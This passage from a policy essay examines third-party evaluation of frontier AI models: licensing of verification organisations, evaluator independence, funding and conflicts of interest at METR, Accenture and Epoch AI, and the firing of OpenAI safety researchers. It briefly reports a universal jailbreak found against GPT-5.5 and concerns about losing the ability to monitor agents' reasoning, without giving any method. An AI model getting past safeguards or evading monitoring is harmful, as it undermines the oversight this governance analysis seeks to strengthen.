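The compliance audit is the easier task because the company has already written down its promises. The auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Congress could give documents such as AEF-1 and AI 800-2 legal weight through this phrase without naming them, because an auditor who ignored them would have to explain why the methods used instead were generally accepted.

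According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the developer would choose a licensed IVO for the assessment and give the IVO access to its operations and records. The results would go to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if something compromised the IVO's independence from the AI industry.

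The standard IVOs must apply is harder to work with than the licensing rules. The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Task suites and cyber ranges measure a model's abilities, not its benefits, and they give at most part of the evidence needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite verdicts because one expects greater benefits from AI in medicine.

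An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This discourages IVOs from approving models too easily, but it also encourages them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

In the autumn of 2026, the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on 17 September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package including the bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office expected the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it did, the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 might never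 take place.

### A promise without a penalty

On 29 September 2026, while that bill waited in committee, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

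The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI tied its November agreements with evaluators to it. It also applied immediately, whereas Illinois's audits start in 2028. But a company that signed can decide how much its auditor sees, and can change its mind. Under the Illinois law, a company can't skip a year's audit, and under the FRONTIER Act, it couldn't keep an unwelcome assessment from the government.

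### Codify now or wait

Supporters of early rules can argue that they would make results easier to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all published results lacked a basic setting needed to reproduce them, even though anyone could have reported it voluntarily for years. A law that required reporting a short list of settings would probably improve comparability more than further advice would.

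They can also point to the lack of enforcement. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past its safeguards across many requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration before release, and no rule obliged OpenAI to wait. Better methods wouldn't have helped, because the institute lacked only the right to use the one it had.

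The argument for waiting to standardize evaluation methods is that they go out of date. ISO usually schedules 18 to 36 months to develop a new standard. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons would grow about 32-fold in 18 months and about 1,000-fold in 36, if the trend held. A task suite chosen at the start would be useless by the time the standard was published. A law passed in 2025 that required developers to report SWE-bench Verified scores would now require a score that OpenAI no longer considers informative.

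Evaluators also still disagree about the form reports should take. UK AISI reports that members of the international network left open how flexible a report template should be, because evaluations vary so much. The ways developers give evaluators access are changing too. According to MINT Research, Google DeepMind staff have described evaluations in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. A rule written on the assumption that developers always see the prompts might prohibit this arrangement, or fail to require it where it would help.

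These objections apply much more to tests, thresholds and technical arrangements than to duties. A requirement to name the harness, keep full logs, identify the exact model version and state what the evaluator couldn't examine would have been as useful for GPT-4 as for GPT-6 Astra, and so would a right to test the final configuration. Lawmakers have good reason to write duties like these into law now, but little reason to include a specific benchmark.

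Somebody still has to decide which methods are good enough, or a company could meet its duties with a carefully documented but worthless test. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of this to competing IVOs, within minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". The point is sound, though Fathom has an obvious interest in the model's success. However, letting IVOs choose their own methods makes assessments harder to compare. If one developer's IVO uses long software projects and another's uses short hacking tasks, two favourable assessments may have little in common.

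In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) observed that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of the evaluations that the EU's AI Act had made compulsory. They propose a middle course in which the law would require evaluation, while a permanent taskforce inside the bodies that the Act created would develop the standards and revise them as risks and methods change.

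This suits the field better than either a fixed test or an open market of methods, because every developer would face the same current standard. But companies would have to obey rules that could change without a parliamentary vote, so they would need notice and a right to object. The people best able to write the standards work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would gain a great deal if their methods became compulsory. A taskforce could also be as slow as the committees it was meant to improve on.

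A fixed expiry date would reduce that last risk. If each approved method lapsed after, say, 12 months unless the taskforce renewed it, delay would end the use of an outdated test rather than prolong it. Regulators could still compare results from one year to the next if some models were tested with both the old method and its replacement.

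## Independence, funding and accountability

Rules that require independent assessors rarely define independence. Illinois wants its auditors "financially independent", but an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company in other ways. At least five kinds of independence matter, and an evaluator can have some without the others:

- Financial independence concerns who pays for the evaluation.
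- Commercial independence concerns other business between the evaluator and the company.
- Personal independence concerns the jobs, shares and friendships of the people who do the work.
- Intellectual independence concerns who chooses the questions, the methods and the conclusions.
- Independence of access concerns whether an evaluator can see what it needs, and go on seeing it, without the company's goodwill.

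### METR's money

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

METR's income has grown quickly. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report from October 2026, reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single source, more than all the contributions METR recorded that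 year. If donors spread the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, less than double its 2024 contributions.

METR is financially independent except that AI companies let it use their models for free. It uses the tokens they supply for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free access for evaluations doesn't make an evaluator less independent, but free access for its other work gives it something to lose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. METR discloses that it receives tokens but not their value, so readers can't judge how much losing them would matter.

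### Shared funders and careers

METR's critics focus on where its donors made their money and where its staff gained their experience. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic, according to the Argentine news site El Destape.

METR has links to AI companies through its funders and staff. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz among the other investors. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. METR tells donors that it doesn't accept donations from company employees, but it doesn't mention investors there. The list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders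 can't tell how much of METR's money comes from these sources. El Destape reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* confirms that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at two of the three.

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a broader case against the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve evaluation organisations behind the AEF-1 standard. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that create the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Many of these donors think AI could cause a catastrophe.

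Several of his details are easy to confirm. He names Rajiv Dattani as a METR board member and former chief operating officer who advised Transluce when it was founded. The Forum's list of signatories describes Dattani as now a co-founder of an AI insurance company. METR's staff page also shows how small the field is. It lists Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the paper behind Epoch AI's index, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for Redwood Research when he investigated the Hugging Face attack. But the claim that charities create the evaluators doesn't fit METR, which Barnes started inside an existing research group.

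Bak-Coleman relies on a question from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity with oil money had funded the evaluators. Many reasonable people would trust such evaluators less, though he doesn't claim to have found a biased assessment.

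METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes Apollo's own policy. In the forum debate *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one participant defends the movement of staff between companies and evaluators as common in regulation generally, which is true but doesn't make the practice harmless. A better, practical defence is that until recently, few people learned how frontier models are trained without working at a company that trains them.

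METR's record is also some evidence of its independence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, a criticism that a captured evaluator would have been reluctant to make. But a critic could reply that donors who fear a catastrophe welcome such findings. Friendships with company staff may make an evaluator lenient, while its donors' beliefs may make it alarmist, and these biases may not cancel out. The better protection is to publish enough data for people without either tie to redo the analysis.

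### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture has the opposite profile to METR. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Accenture reported revenue of about $70 billion for its 2025 financial year, so it has little need for the fee.

Accenture has a larger interest in Anthropic's success. The two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025 to sell AI to businesses. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude's use, and that it had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier. A finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt a product Accenture sells. In conformity assessment terms, Accenture is close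 to a second party because it has a user's interest in what it tests.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture may still meet the company's own definition of independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a firm of about 799,000 people, can meet those conditions while earning a good deal from selling Claude. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers too, so the same conflict of interest could arise at OpenAI.

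Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but this isn't a budget for inspecting Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the money as a way to build capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety.

The arrangement has advantages because Accenture can hire quickly and knows how businesses use these models. A separate team with its own managers, and with pay that didn't depend on sales of Claude, would reduce the conflict, though not as much as choosing a firm that doesn't sell Claude.

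### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

An evaluator can also lose control of its test. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it, whereas earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after this announcement.

In January 2025, after a contractor complained online, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Their contract had barred disclosure of the partnership until around the launch of o3, so many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It then published the terms, under which OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems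 and would receive the solutions to all but 50.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different set of problems. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the benchmark.

The 50 held-back solutions allow a more direct check, because a model trained on the other answers should do worse on these 50 problems. But the check is weak. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for 50 problems and 3 for 250. The scores would have to differ by about 13 points to make chance an unlikely explanation, so a model could gain several points from seeing the answers without anyone being able to prove it.

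Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its *Funders* page lists its clients and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project. It still works for the companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI, listed in 2026 for a data audit of FrontierMath. A company that has seen most of the answers is well placed to find mistakes in them, but it also has an interest in which mistakes get fixed. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial stake in the industry it measures.

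### Who gets in, and who may talk to them

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

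METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio's principles say a developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. The two rules are compatible only if Anthropic never refuses permission for that reason.

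METR's new terms are also better than those it accepted shortly before. According to Tom's Guide, when METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. But Anthropic invited METR, and no law requires the company to do so again.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

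Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR's investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

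OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that their firing had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

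Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the two sides may be describing the same conversations. An employee who helps an investigator understand an incident will sometimes have to decide on the spot whether a detail is covered. If the employee can lose a job over that decision, the safest course is to say little. Balesni said former colleagues were already afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. Such fear would damage later investigations even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

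OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research limits substantive interviews to approved employees. Staff at least know whether they may give such interviews, but only the approved employees are protected. A company could instead put in writing what its staff may tell a named evaluator, treat good-faith mistakes as errors rather than misconduct, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command settle disputes.

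### The Forum's five conditions

AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit from its demands.

One of the five conditions is that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. OpenAI has four groups. Anthropic has METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and says it is talking to others. The remaining conditions apply to each arrangement separately:

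| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editorial control and no other significant business with the company | Mostly met, apart from free tokens | Not met | Depends on Apollo's other sales |
| Openness about methods, access and findings, with narrow redactions | Mostly met | Reporting terms unsettled | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Funding is separate, legal protection unclear | Not met for funding, since Anthropic pays | Unclear |
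| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Close | Promised | Not met |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the letter's signatories want, but doesn't fully match it. Anthropic can withhold legally privileged information, which isn't among the letter's grounds for redaction. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to contact a company's board directly.

The letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but it would protect only the evaluators from retaliation, not the employees who talk to them. The dismissals at OpenAI came about two weeks later.

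### What older professions got wrong

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside the largest banks. Company auditors and credit-rating agencies also judge organisations on the public's behalf. The table gives American practice:

| | Who pays | Who appoints | Who is liable | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit-rating agencies | Usually the borrower | The borrower | The agency, though it can argue that ratings are opinions | Mortgage securities before 2008 |
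| Auditors of listed companies | The company | Independent directors | The audit firm, to investors and regulators | Enron, 2001 |
| Resident bank examiners | Banks, largely through compulsory fees | The government | Rarely anyone personally, but the agency answers to Congress | JPMorgan's trading losses, 2012 |

Credit rating agencies show the danger of letting the assessed party choose its assessor. A borrower could hire whichever agency seemed most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Developers would also choose their verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill requires these organisations to hold a licence that the government can revoke. Wrong credit ratings are easier to detect than wrong AI evaluations, because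 thousands of bonds mature or default and investors can eventually see which ratings were wrong. An AI evaluator that judges the risk of a catastrophe to be very low may be wrong for years before any event reveals the error.

Auditing has more direct lessons for Accenture. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audited, and it made independent directors responsible for appointing auditors. It also made an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company that had hired a member of its audit team into a senior financial post. AI evaluators could adopt a similar pause when people move between them and the developers they evaluate, in either direction. Korbak and Balesni had come to OpenAI from evaluators, the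 UK AI Security Institute and Apollo.

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to write, and they have a legal right to see the books. AI evaluators have neither. Allowing lawsuits against evaluators for their mistakes, as investors can sue auditors, would probably favour large firms such as Accenture, because one lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't ask them to leave, and they can order it to change. METR depends on public pressure instead, and it can publish much of what it finds, whereas examiners' reports are mostly secret.

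In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the comparison, saying that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right about the workload, but adding people would not be enough. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan, but none worked in the offices of the unit whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. Where evaluators look matters at least as much as how many there are, which is a good reason to let them choose where to look.

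### Who checks the evaluators

In practice, METR answers to its board, its donors and the companies that give it access, and it also has a reputation to protect. Its president, Chris Painter, told an interviewer that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", Business Standard reports, but the public can't appoint METR's board, cut its budget or order it to reopen an evaluation.

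METR didn't seek an auditing role at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. METR wanted to develop methods that others could use, but companies and politicians have since come to rely on it for much more.

Error correction works best when evaluators publish their data. METR corrected its own fitting mistake in March 2026, Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, and outside statisticians could question the shape of METR's curve because they had the data. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's study of Anthropic because the evidence is confidential. A second evaluator with the same access could, and Anthropic already hosts more than one outside organisation. Anthropic could give a second group METR's data and ask for an independent estimate before either group saw the other's.

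Third-party evaluation also lacks a real system of appeal. A company can usually comment on a draft, but a rival that considers a comparison unfair, or a citizen who thinks a risk was missed, can only write to the evaluator or complain in public. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that at a workshop in October 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for showing which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. State registers and licences may eventually provide such a framework. An appeals panel could start sooner, with power to order a correction or a retest but not to suppress a report.

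The organisations most likely to check one another are also financially connected. The UK AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, is METR's partner and one of its funders. The European AI Office pays both METR and Epoch AI for technical advice. These are sensible uses of public money, but they mean that agreement between these bodies is not entirely independent evidence.

Staff are also scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers even with its new money. Placing six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, more than 70% of METR's staff. That would leave few to build new tests or check what the embedded teams had written.

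### Whose risks get tested

The best-known evaluators are nearly all American or British, and they mainly study loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. These risks are serious for everyone, but they are also the ones that worry a fairly small group of funders and governments. If nobody funds tests for other harms, people may assume those harms don't exist.

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. They distinguish the power to decide what a test contains from control over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. In the African projects, evaluators who could decide a test's contents but didn't control these resources never achieved more than partial independence.

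Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks over the three exercises. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself, though it may have been able to. If Kenya later suspected that a new model was helping fraudsters in Kiswahili, it might have to wait for a richer country to repeat the test.

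More credits for using models would help Kenya only as long as the provider wanted to supply them. Adan and colleagues want evaluators to control priorities, methods and publication, and to have some assurance that they can continue. For the network, this could mean giving each member a fixed share of computing for tests it chooses, with all members' results published in the same form.

### Four ways to pay

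Clients are the quickest source of money. Vals AI, a company, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Critics worry that evaluators will go easy on clients to keep their business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects such firms to "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but it pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent.

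Philanthropy allows an evaluator to publish findings that no client would pay for. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that if safety organisations depend on wealth derived from Anthropic, they become less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, however honest their staff are. Organisations whose views suit the donors grow faster than the rest, so this can happen without any donor interfering.

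This dependence is worse when most of an evaluator's money comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving provided about $48 million of the $50 million (96%) in donations to Epoch AI whose amounts have been published. The foundation mainly distributes the fortune of Moskovitz, the early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna. There is no sign that it has influenced Epoch AI's results, but Epoch AI would find it very hard to replace that money.

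Public funding frees evaluators from relying on clients or donors and suits work that requires secret information, but it exposes them to politics. A new minister can change what an institute studies, as the US Commerce Secretary did with CAISI in 2025, and a government that wants its national companies to succeed may not welcome unfavorable findings about them. Public bodies also struggle to match the salaries AI companies offer.

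A levy would legally require every large developer to pay into a common fund, and an independent board would assign evaluators. A company couldn't then punish a harsh evaluator by withholding payment. The levy needn't be large. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its record six months.

American banking shows how a levy can fail. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees on the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. Some lenders could also choose their supervisor by changing their type of licence, as Countrywide did in 2007. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office in the reforms that followed. An AI levy would have similar problems if a few companies supplied nearly all the money and could influence who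 sat on the board.

A levy is still the best of the four for routine assessments, as long as companies can't choose their evaluator or avoid the fee by switching regulators. Philanthropy works better for questions that neither companies nor governments want asked, especially if evaluators limit how much they take from any one donor. Anthropic and the other developers could set up a pooled fund without waiting for a law, but any of them could stop paying after a report it disliked.
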